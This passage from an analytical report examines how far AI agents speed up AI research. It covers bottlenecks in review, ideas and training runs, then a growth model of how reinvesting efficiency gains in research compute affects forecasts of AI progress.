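| Share of work that agents speed up | Agents 10× as fast | Agents 100× as fast | Agents take no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 80% | 3.6× | 4.8× | 5× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) concludes from this law that each further step towards full automation brings a larger speed-up than the last. With agents 100 times as fast as people, automating 90 per cent of the work instead of 80 per cent raises the overall speed-up from 4.8× to 9.2×, and automating 99 per cent raises it to 50×. A company that keeps people doing one small step therefore loses more speed as it automates the rest.

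The computer scientist John Gustafson replied to Amdahl in 1988 that more processors also let people take on larger problems, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) presents the two arguments together. A company can likewise run more projects at once. How much this helps depends on what fills the remaining two weeks of each project. If the project is waiting for a training run that needs no attention, researchers can start other projects. If the two weeks are a researcher's own working time, that researcher can finish at most 26 projects a year, five times as many as when they did all ten weeks' work themselves.

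### Choosing a direction

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could direct a project themselves. They took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect that its data had changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own tokens and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

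The agents did almost all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one software fault. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' early ideas resembled the authors', but the agents gave up on them too soon. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, mostly based on small tests, then spent its remaining time on a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had looked for wouldn't work.

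More computing power would probably not have fixed either paper, because both agents left more than half of their token budget unused. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent used its whole budget in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes. Longer reasoning did help somewhat, since trial runs without it had produced weaker literature reviews and much worse writing.

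Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and had already answered the questions in their own way. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and some members had previously argued that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely soon. The team also acknowledges that AI progress may depend less on open-ended questions than on improving a known score. Agents do much better when they have such a score, as when nine copies of Claude outperformed two researchers.

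OpenAI's researchers still provide most of the ideas for its models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). Those who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said their idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

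Better agents alone may not remove this limit, because a company can choose to leave decisions to people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* counts research as fully handed over only when agents have both the ability and the authority to make decisions. At OpenAI, people still decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

### Checking the work

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that someone had needed to step in at least once in more than half of successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November, it estimated that agents could complete 35 per cent of such tasks on their own in October, up from 13 per cent in March. Part of that rise may have come from researchers changing which tasks they gave agents.

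If a researcher spends an hour on instructions, corrections and checking for each task, they can handle about eight tasks a day, whether they have ten instances or a thousand. If better agents cut that hour to 30 minutes, the researcher can handle about 16.

How much help agents need varies greatly with the task. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives success rates of 72 per cent for answering technical questions, 29 per cent for building environments in which to train and test models, and 25 per cent for code that runs models and serves them to users. Such code is one source of efficiency gains, so people may still have to do much of the work that makes inference cheaper.

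The most detailed figures on review come from an ordinary software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally checks before it is added.

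By April 2026 the average active developer was making 2.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the number of pull requests by about 1.5. The exact size of this effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. People therefore commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, roughly in line with the growth in reviewers. Reviewers kept up with the rest mostly by approving more changes without comment, while AI reviewers extended their coverage from about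 19 to 84 per cent.

Spending on AI grew much faster than output. From July 2025 to April 2026, the company's monthly bill for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while each developer's pull requests rose about 1.7-fold. Some of the twentyfold rise in spending probably came from developers switching from another tool, whose cost isn't included in these figures, and the later pull requests were larger. Even so, the company paid far more for each pull request, and its conditions were favourable, with no cap on AI use and many new projects.

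Public code from AI developers shows a weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that had no trace of AI. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so a few very active contributors probably caused it.

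### More code than finished software

Demands on people's time can also build up after review. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for sharing and managing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from software that suggests the next line to agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of related changes.

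| Measure of output | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Commits rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. The pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort at the next stage, which means extra code is worth little without people to turn it into a product. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose overall but total use of new apps did not.

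These figures are about software, and the gains in research could be larger or smaller. Researchers may run the code for an experiment once and throw it away, so they can skip much of the checking and packaging that a product needs. They also don't have to wait for customers to discover a new app. On the other hand, a faulty experiment can produce a believable number that nobody questions, whereas users soon complain about a broken app. Even many extra experiments may lead to no discovery.

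### Steps that have to wait

Some research steps depend on the result of the step before. For example, a team might test three changes to a training method each day, keep the best one and try three more on top of it the next day. In ten days it runs 30 tests. With enough computing power, it could test every combination on the first day, but that would take 59,049 tests (ten threes multiplied together), and the team would have to know all the options in advance. Testing every combination for three days' work would take 27 tests instead of 9, so a company can reasonably save time this way only when the sequence is short. It can also save time by running fewer, faster instances.

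A long training run creates a similar delay. A final run can last months, as GPT-4.5's probably did, and having more agents wait for it doesn't make it finish sooner. A line of research that needs four 120-day runs in a row takes about 16 months, even if agents do all the work between runs instantly.

Doubling the number of chips would ideally halve the length of a run, although larger groups of chips tend to lose more time exchanging data. More efficient inference can also shorten a reinforcement learning run on the same chips, to 40 per cent of its length in the earlier example. Agents can meanwhile work on anything that doesn't depend on the result, so a long run delays one line of research more than it delays the whole company.

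### Data and shared systems

Chan and colleagues point out that past AI progress relied heavily on internet data and expert demonstrations. Computing power can replace some of this, because models can write artificial examples or train on problems whose answers a program can check. But it can't replace every measurement of the outside world. If a company wants to know whether its model improves doctors' decisions over six months, it has to wait six months whether it runs one instance or a thousand. The extra instances could help design a better trial, which might save the company from repeating it.

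Instances also depend on shared systems, such as the queue for chips, the company's code repository and the service where training runs execute programs. New chips shorten the queue but don't fix a broken service. When OpenAI shut down one such service in July 2026, it could do far less reinforcement learning, even though it still had its chips. Adding instances can tighten these limits, because they send more jobs to the same systems and give security staff more activity to monitor.

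### When agents take over the scarce work

Limits on people's time can ease as agents learn to do some of their work. Several OpenAI teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers fix their experiments, and attendance fell during 2026. One team stopped its sessions and now spends the time improving its systems. Posts also fell on one of the main internal channels where researchers ask for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other channel run by people that took over the questions. The company's staff say agents are very good at this kind of troubleshooting. The drop in requests doesn't prove that agents' answers are as good as a colleague's, but it gives colleagues more time for other work.

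Agents can take over review as well. At the software company, the share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise as AI did more of the reviewing. AI-written changes also didn't seem more likely to be followed by a repair from the same author within two weeks. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss faults that take longer to appear.

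In the NeurIPS experiment, the agents' own AI reviewer raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts and never accepted a draft in 15 rounds. It may not have been a good judge, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. The agents responded to the criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying the different approach they needed, so faster review alone wouldn't have produced a good paper.

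People can also redesign their work around whatever is scarce. At the software company, developers made about 12 per cent more pull requests when they first adopted AI and roughly twice as many after nine months. Adoption raised output by 44 per cent in projects started since 2022, but by only about 12 per cent in older ones. Some of the limit seems to come from habits and old systems that a company can change, although the models were also improving during those months.

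A research team could make similar changes. It could give agents the questions that have a clear score and leave the rest to people. Agents could also discard the 90 results out of 100 that look like failures, so a researcher would have only ten to read. The risk is that a good result could be among those discarded.

### Has the limit gone, or only moved?

A project might take four days of coding, three days of experiments and three days of review. If agents cut the coding to one day but produce so many results that review takes six, the project still takes ten days. To find out whether it has removed a limit, a company should therefore measure the time from an idea to a checked result, and how many checked results it gets each month.

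A direct test would give randomly chosen teams twice as many instances for several months, with enough chips for their experiments, and count the findings that others can reproduce. If the number doubles, nothing else was holding the instances back. If it barely rises while unread results pile up, the limit is review. If the teams read everything but find little worth keeping, they may be short of good ideas, or their instances may be repeating each other's work.

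A company can always save review time by checking less, so it also needs to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. It could plant known errors in a sample of results and compare how many the AI and human reviewers find. If the AI reviewers find as many as people do and researchers spend less time on each result, review has become less of a limit. If more errors get through, the company may later lose the time it saved, when other work depends on a false result.

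Some companies' thresholds would detect the removal of a limit better than others. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement, which a model reaches if it helps each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would. By one measure OpenAI's models may already be close, since Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. But every researcher could have such an assistant and still spend days waiting for a training run. Anthropic's threshold is two years of AI progress in one year, based on the average pace from 2018 to 2024. A company would struggle to reach that by speeding up only one stage of research.

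OpenAI's researchers' use of agents has risen sharply since May 2026, but the company's models have so far improved only slightly faster. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, the models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, compared with Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024. The two versions of the index may not be fully comparable, and models released by November probably owe much to research that OpenAI did before the increase in agent use.

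## How much does reinvestment change forecasts of AI progress?

Reinvestment can determine whether AI progress speeds up or slows down, but only if research productivity is neither very high nor very low. Current estimates are too uncertain to rule out very high, very low or intermediate productivity. If the supply of chips keeps growing quickly, reinvestment matters less over the next few years, because researchers get some of the new chips even when every efficiency gain goes to serving customers.

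### A model with fixed chips

Jones's equation for technological progress can also describe AI efficiency. If A is the amount of AI work that one unit of compute can do, and R is research input, the growth rate of A is

k × R^λ × A^(−β)

where k is a constant and λ, as before, is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder further gains become (it equals 1 − φ in Jones's version). Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 as illustrative values. Doubling research input then makes efficiency grow about 1.5 times as fast. But once efficiency has doubled, the same research input produces only about three quarters as much growth.

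Now suppose that AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and research keeps a constant share of them. Research input then rises in proportion to efficiency, because the same chips do more work. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. With the illustrative values, the growth rate is 58 per cent higher after efficiency has risen tenfold.

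A company doesn't have to keep research's share constant. If research input rises as A^ψ, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λψ − β), and growth accelerates only if

λψ > β

The reinvestment exponent, ψ, is this report's addition to the standard model. With the illustrative values, growth accelerates at ψ = 1 and slows at ψ = 0.5, with the boundary at 0.67. The table shows how long efficiency takes to rise by different amounts if it starts out tripling each year.

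| ψ | 10× | 100× | 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 years | 12 years | 34 years |
| 0.5 | 2.4 years | 5.3 years | 9.1 years |
| 0.67 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 1.7 years | 2.7 years | 3.4 years |

How the savings are used makes only a modest difference to the first tenfold gain, as long as research gets some of them, but it matters far more for a thousandfold gain. Taken literally, the last row implies infinite efficiency after about four and a half years, so the model must stop being accurate before then.

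For a small efficiency gain, ψ equals the share of freed compute that goes to research divided by research's existing share. In the 100-unit company, agents use one sixth of inference compute. If they get one sixth of the freed compute, ψ is 1. If they get a twelfth, ψ is 0.5, and the number of agents grows while their share of the chips shrinks. At the boundary of 0.67, they get 11 per cent of the freed compute, so the company could give customers almost nine tenths of it without slowing progress.

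### Low shares and rising shares

Giving research a low but constant share of chips delays progress without changing the condition for acceleration. If agents have one sixth of the chips instead of all of them, research input is one sixth as large and efficiency grows about a third as fast. At ψ = 1, a thousandfold gain then takes ten years instead of 3.4. Growth still accelerates, because λ and β haven't changed.

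This delay matters most in forecasts that start from the number of AI researchers a company's chips could run, such as Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million for OpenAI. Forecasts that start from the observed pace of progress already include the effect of today's allocation, so reducing them for a low research share would count the delay twice.

Research input can grow faster than efficiency only until research uses most of the chips. When the 100-unit company gave agents all the compute freed by a fourfold efficiency gain, their work rose 19-fold, which implies a ψ of about 2.1. Suppose efficiency then rises fourfold again while customers' use stays the same. Customers' compute falls from 10 units to 2.5, so agents' compute can rise only from 38 units to 45.5. Their work grows 4.8-fold and ψ falls to about 1.1, and ψ can't exceed 1 once agents have all the chips.

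OpenAI may be in one of these temporary periods. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 announcement in which OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for "internal coding inference" had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it more than doubled each month on average. If agents now use 1.5 per cent of research compute, a very rough estimate, they would use all of it within six months at that pace.

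Cheaper inference probably doesn't explain most of this growth. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents rose from about $150 in early July to $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, researchers used agents more because the agents had become more capable, and treating the whole increase as a response to efficiency would greatly overstate ψ.

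### When experiments don't get cheaper

The condition λψ > β assumes that a gain in efficiency helps every part of research, but cheaper inference mainly helps agents. If agents have a weight of θ in research, the elasticity of substitution is 1 and nothing else becomes more efficient, the condition becomes

λθψ > β

With the 20 per cent weight used earlier for agents, the left side is 0.12 at ψ = 1, below the β of 0.4. With equal weights on agents and experiments, it is 0.3, still below β. In both cases, growth would slow even if research kept its full share of compute.

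In Forethought's 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a reason to expect a better result, which is that improved algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too. If that continues, research input can again rise in step with efficiency, although Whitfill and Wu's objection about experiments near the size of the largest models still applies. Whether better algorithms make experiments more efficient may therefore matter more than how a company divides its chips between researchers and customers.

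### Which side of the boundary?

It is hard to measure λ and β separately, but growth rates give an estimate of their ratio. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the effect of increasing research input exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of further gains, so

λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input

Growth then accelerates if ψ exceeds the inverse of this ratio. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of how quickly the compute needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen, and assume that research input triples each year. The table applies the formula to those figures, using logarithms to compare the growth rates.

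| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | λ/β | ψ needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5× | 0.37 | Above 2.7 |
| Initial training, leading models | 2.5× | 0.83 | Above 1.2 |
| Initial training, 2024 estimate | 3× | 1.0 | Above 1.0 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5× | 1.1 | Above 0.88 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10× | 2.1 | Above 0.48 |

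In the first two rows, growth would not keep accelerating under any allocation, because ψ can't stay above 1. In the last row, a company could let research's share of its chips shrink as efficiency improved and still see progress accelerate. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on allocation only when the ratio is moderately above 1. These estimates measure training efficiency, so applying them to agents also assumes that inference efficiency improves at a similar rate.

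Eth and Davidson conclude that the ratio is probably above 1. They compared the pace of software improvement in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the growth in the number of researchers. But researchers' access to compute also grew, which allowed more experiments. If those extra experiments produced some of the improvement, the comparison overstates the effect of adding researchers, and therefore the ratio.

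In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett cite earlier work which found that runaway software progress was "about as likely as not" if researchers' effort was the only input. They think it is less likely if research also needs experiments. Among the software fields they compare, AI has had both the fastest progress and the fastest growth in experiment compute, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, though it doesn't show how far extra researchers could replace them.

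The ratio may also change as AI takes over research. Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most with improvements that are easy to test, such as faster inference, and less with new model designs. Some of the easier improvements are limited. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's potential can at most double in speed. Agents could therefore make rapid efficiency gains at first and then run out of easy ones.

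Crossing the boundary might not be obvious at first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold by comparing the strength of the feedback with the rising difficulty of research. According to the paper, AI development can pass this threshold before any acceleration is visible, and rapid progress can also happen without passing it. In the illustrative model, ψ = 0.7 is just above the boundary, and at that value efficiency would be growing only about 15 per cent faster after a thousandfold gain than at the start.

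### What published forecasts assume

Most published forecasts either assume how much compute goes to research or project it as part of a wider scenario. Few derive it from what a company would earn by using its chips differently.

| Forecast | Computing power | Treatment of research's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Fixed | Competition from customers is not one of the main forces | Acceleration is likely after AI automates AI research |
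| AI 2027 | Leading company's grows 3.4× a year | Research grows at the expense of customers | About a million superintelligent copies by the end of 2027 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, baseline | Fixed | Research keeps a fixed amount | Feedback is not yet strong enough |
| Cunningham and colleagues, with economic feedback | Grows with output | Each use of compute grows with output | No numerical estimate |

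Forethought's simulation of a software intelligence explosion and Chan and colleagues' supplement both effectively assume ψ = 1. Epoch AI's GATE model includes a loop through economic output, which has no direct equivalent in a model with fixed chips.

AI 2027 gives the most detailed allocation of compute. It projects that in 2027 the leading company will use 35 per cent of its compute for research experiments, 20 per cent to generate training data and 5 to 10 per cent to run AI researchers. Training runs and serving customers each get about 20 per cent. Romeo Dean, who wrote the forecast, notes that this part depends much more on the scenario's rapid progress than his estimates of chip production do. The expected progress is part of the reason research gets so much compute, so the allocation is weak independent evidence for the scenario.

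Moving chips from customers to research adds less to this forecast than getting new chips. If a company cut customers' share of its compute from 50 per cent, roughly OpenAI's figure for 2025, to 20 per cent, its research compute would rise 1.6-fold. At the forecast's growth rate of 3.4-fold a year, the company's total compute would grow that much in less than five months. This one-time shift would make research about a third faster at λ = 0.6.

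### A test based on capability

Cunningham and colleagues' baseline doesn't treat better AI mainly as a larger number of copies. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, and the more capable model contributes more to research on the same compute. Progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from efficiency > 1

The first term, the ratio λ/β, is set at 1. The last comes from a scaling relationship in which a 1 per cent rise in training efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index. With these figures, reaching the threshold would require each extra point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more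 productive.

One estimate of the recent gain is about 9 per cent per point. Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and leading Claude models had gained 16 points since the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. A gain of 9 per cent per point compounds to roughly a fourfold increase over 16 points. The estimate is probably too high, because it relies on staff's own impressions and a faster engineer doesn't speed up every part of research. But the gain per point appears to be rising, so an average over the period may understate the latest value.

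Under the same paper's assumptions, the research gain from capability equals γ × S, where S is the share of all research spending that goes to running agents. γ compares the effect of better agents with that of more agents, and older studies put it between 0.15 and 0.3 per point on the index. Even at 0.3, S would have to be about 51 per cent to reach the threshold. At 0.15, it would have to be more than 100 per cent, which is impossible.

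That is far above the rough estimates of what agents cost OpenAI, and research spending also includes salaries. The calculation would support a slow forecast if spending shares accurately measured how much each input contributes to research, but they do so only if companies have already found the best mix of inputs. OpenAI's use of agents was still growing very quickly in the summer of 2026, so its researchers had probably not found that mix yet. The estimates of γ also come from older models and different tasks.

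In a note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, call its calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. According to the paper, no public figures exist for how much AI companies spend on inference for research. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much reinvestment has already strengthened the feedback.

### Would companies favour research?

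People who expect research-led growth think companies will give research more chips as the returns to research rise. If a company splits 100 units of compute equally between customers and research, moving 10 units from customers to research immediately cuts its revenue by a fifth. At λ = 0.6, the move makes progress about 12 per cent faster.

If efficiency was tripling each year and revenue rose in proportion, the company's revenue would catch up with its old path after about 21 months, or after ten months if efficiency was growing tenfold a year. Because faster progress shortens this wait, the company might raise research's share just as the feedback becomes stronger. The calculation assumes that customers will buy all the extra work without a price cut, and that customers the company turns away will come back.

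Erdil and Barnett expect most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary work rather than research. They cite a US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that privately funded research added only about 0.2 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. They calculate that including public research raises this to about 0.4 points, a fifth of the 1.9 per cent annual growth in output per hour of labour. Investment in equipment and other capital accounts for around half of that growth. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so the market for automating ordinary work is much larger.

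They also argue that a company captures only part of the value of its discoveries, because others can use or copy them. This gives it less reason to spend on research than the benefit to society would justify.

But national averages may be a poor guide to AI companies. A better training method can improve everything an AI company sells, which is rarely true of a discovery in an ordinary firm. Anthropic also devoted most of its compute to research and internal use while paying customers were waiting. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that national figures may undercount research's contribution, since companies don't receive all the benefits of their research. Using less conservative published estimates, they find that research spending has about as large an effect on output as capital, and half as large an effect as labour.

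Their other argument is that research takes more than abstract reasoning, so by the time AI can do all of a researcher's work, it could already do most other jobs. They judged that AI could do only six of the 14 tasks listed for medical scientists by reasoning alone. Many of the rest involved handling samples or directing studies.

AI research is a less convincing example because most of it is done on computers. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents were working more hours than its researchers, long before AI had taken over most jobs elsewhere. But people still chose most of the research directions and checked the important decisions, so this doesn't show that AI will fully automate AI research before other work. Even if people keep those tasks, AI could raise research productivity enough to attract more chips to research.

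Both sides could be partly right, because most of AI's economic value could come from customers while a small share of its compute still has a large effect on the pace of AI progress.

### When the chip supply grows

New chips increase research input even when research gets none of the compute freed by efficiency gains. The next table again shows the time needed for a thousandfold efficiency gain, but assumes that research also keeps its share of any growth in the chip supply. The 2.6-fold rate matches Li's estimate of growth in the peak capacity of all AI chips in the year to mid-2026.

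| ψ | Fixed chips | Chips grow 1.7× a year | Chips grow 2.6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 years | 7.7 years | 5.3 years |
| 0.5 | 9.1 years | 4.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 0.67 | 6.3 years | 3.5 years | 2.7 years |
| 1 | 3.4 years | 2.3 years | 1.9 years |

With fixed chips, ψ = 0 takes ten times as long as ψ = 1. When chips grow 2.6-fold a year, ψ = 0 takes less than three times as long. The exact dates depend on the invented values of λ and β, but faster chip growth narrows the gap whatever those values are.

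The condition λψ > β still determines whether the feedback can accelerate growth without limit. When λψ is below β, efficiency growth now eventually settles at λ/(β − λψ) times the growth rate of the chip supply instead of fading away. That is 1.5 times at ψ = 0 and 6 times at ψ = 0.5. Forecasters can't conclude from faster progress that the feedback has become self-sustaining, because more chips could have the same effect.

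Growth in the supply of AI chips may slow. AI 2027 projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. Its figure for 2025, the equivalent of 18 million H100s, was close to Epoch AI's later estimate that manufacturers had sold 20 million. AI 2027 forecasts that a shortage of silicon wafers will slow growth in the quantity of chips produced after 2027, from 65 per cent a year to 25 per cent. If each chip kept improving at the forecast rate of 35 per cent a year, the total computing power of chips produced would grow about 1.7-fold a year.

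A leading developer can also increase its computing power by taking a larger share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had about 20 to 30 per cent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. Their combined share could rise at most three- to fivefold, and much less if other companies kept most of their own chips. After that, their combined computing power could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

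AI could also speed up chip production. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill count three feedback loops in AI development, including the familiar one in software. Erdil and Barnett argue that to relieve a chip shortage, AI would have to spread through the whole semiconductor supply chain, and probably further. If so, giving customers more compute could help research, provided some of them make chips, build data centres or supply power.

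### When customers pay for the chips

Cunningham and colleagues' version with economic feedback adds two revenue loops. Revenue pays for more training compute and data in one loop, and for more experiments and agents in the other. Acceleration becomes self-sustaining if the strengths of the research loop and the two revenue loops add up to more than 1.

A rough calculation for a leading developer suggests that revenue could matter as much as research. The 9 per cent gain per point gives the research loop a strength of about 0.56. Developers' revenue has roughly tripled each year while leading models have gained about 14 points a year, so revenue has risen about 8 per cent per point. If better models caused all of that growth, the loop through training compute would add about 0.5. If compute also makes up two thirds of research spending, the loop through experiments and agents would add another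 0.3.

The total would then be about 1.4, enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If better models caused only half of the revenue growth, it would be about 1.0, which is the threshold. These totals are probably too high for the whole industry, because they use the generous estimate of staff productivity and assume that chip prices don't rise when developers spend more. For a single company, they suggest that taking chips from customers could strengthen one feedback loop but weaken two others.

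In the illustrative model, such a trade-off can make little difference at first. A company with ψ = 0.5 and chips growing 2.6-fold a year would reach a tenfold efficiency gain in 1.5 years, while one with ψ = 1 and chips growing 1.7-fold would take 1.3 years. The gap would be wider for a thousandfold gain, which would take the research-led company (ψ = 1) 2.3 years and the other 3.2 years.

The comparison would favour customers more if new algorithms needed ever larger training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. In their extreme example, better algorithms improve a model only if training compute also keeps growing. Extra agents with a fixed stock of chips would then eventually find improvements that the company couldn't use. The company might make faster progress by serving more customers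 and spending the revenue on new chips.
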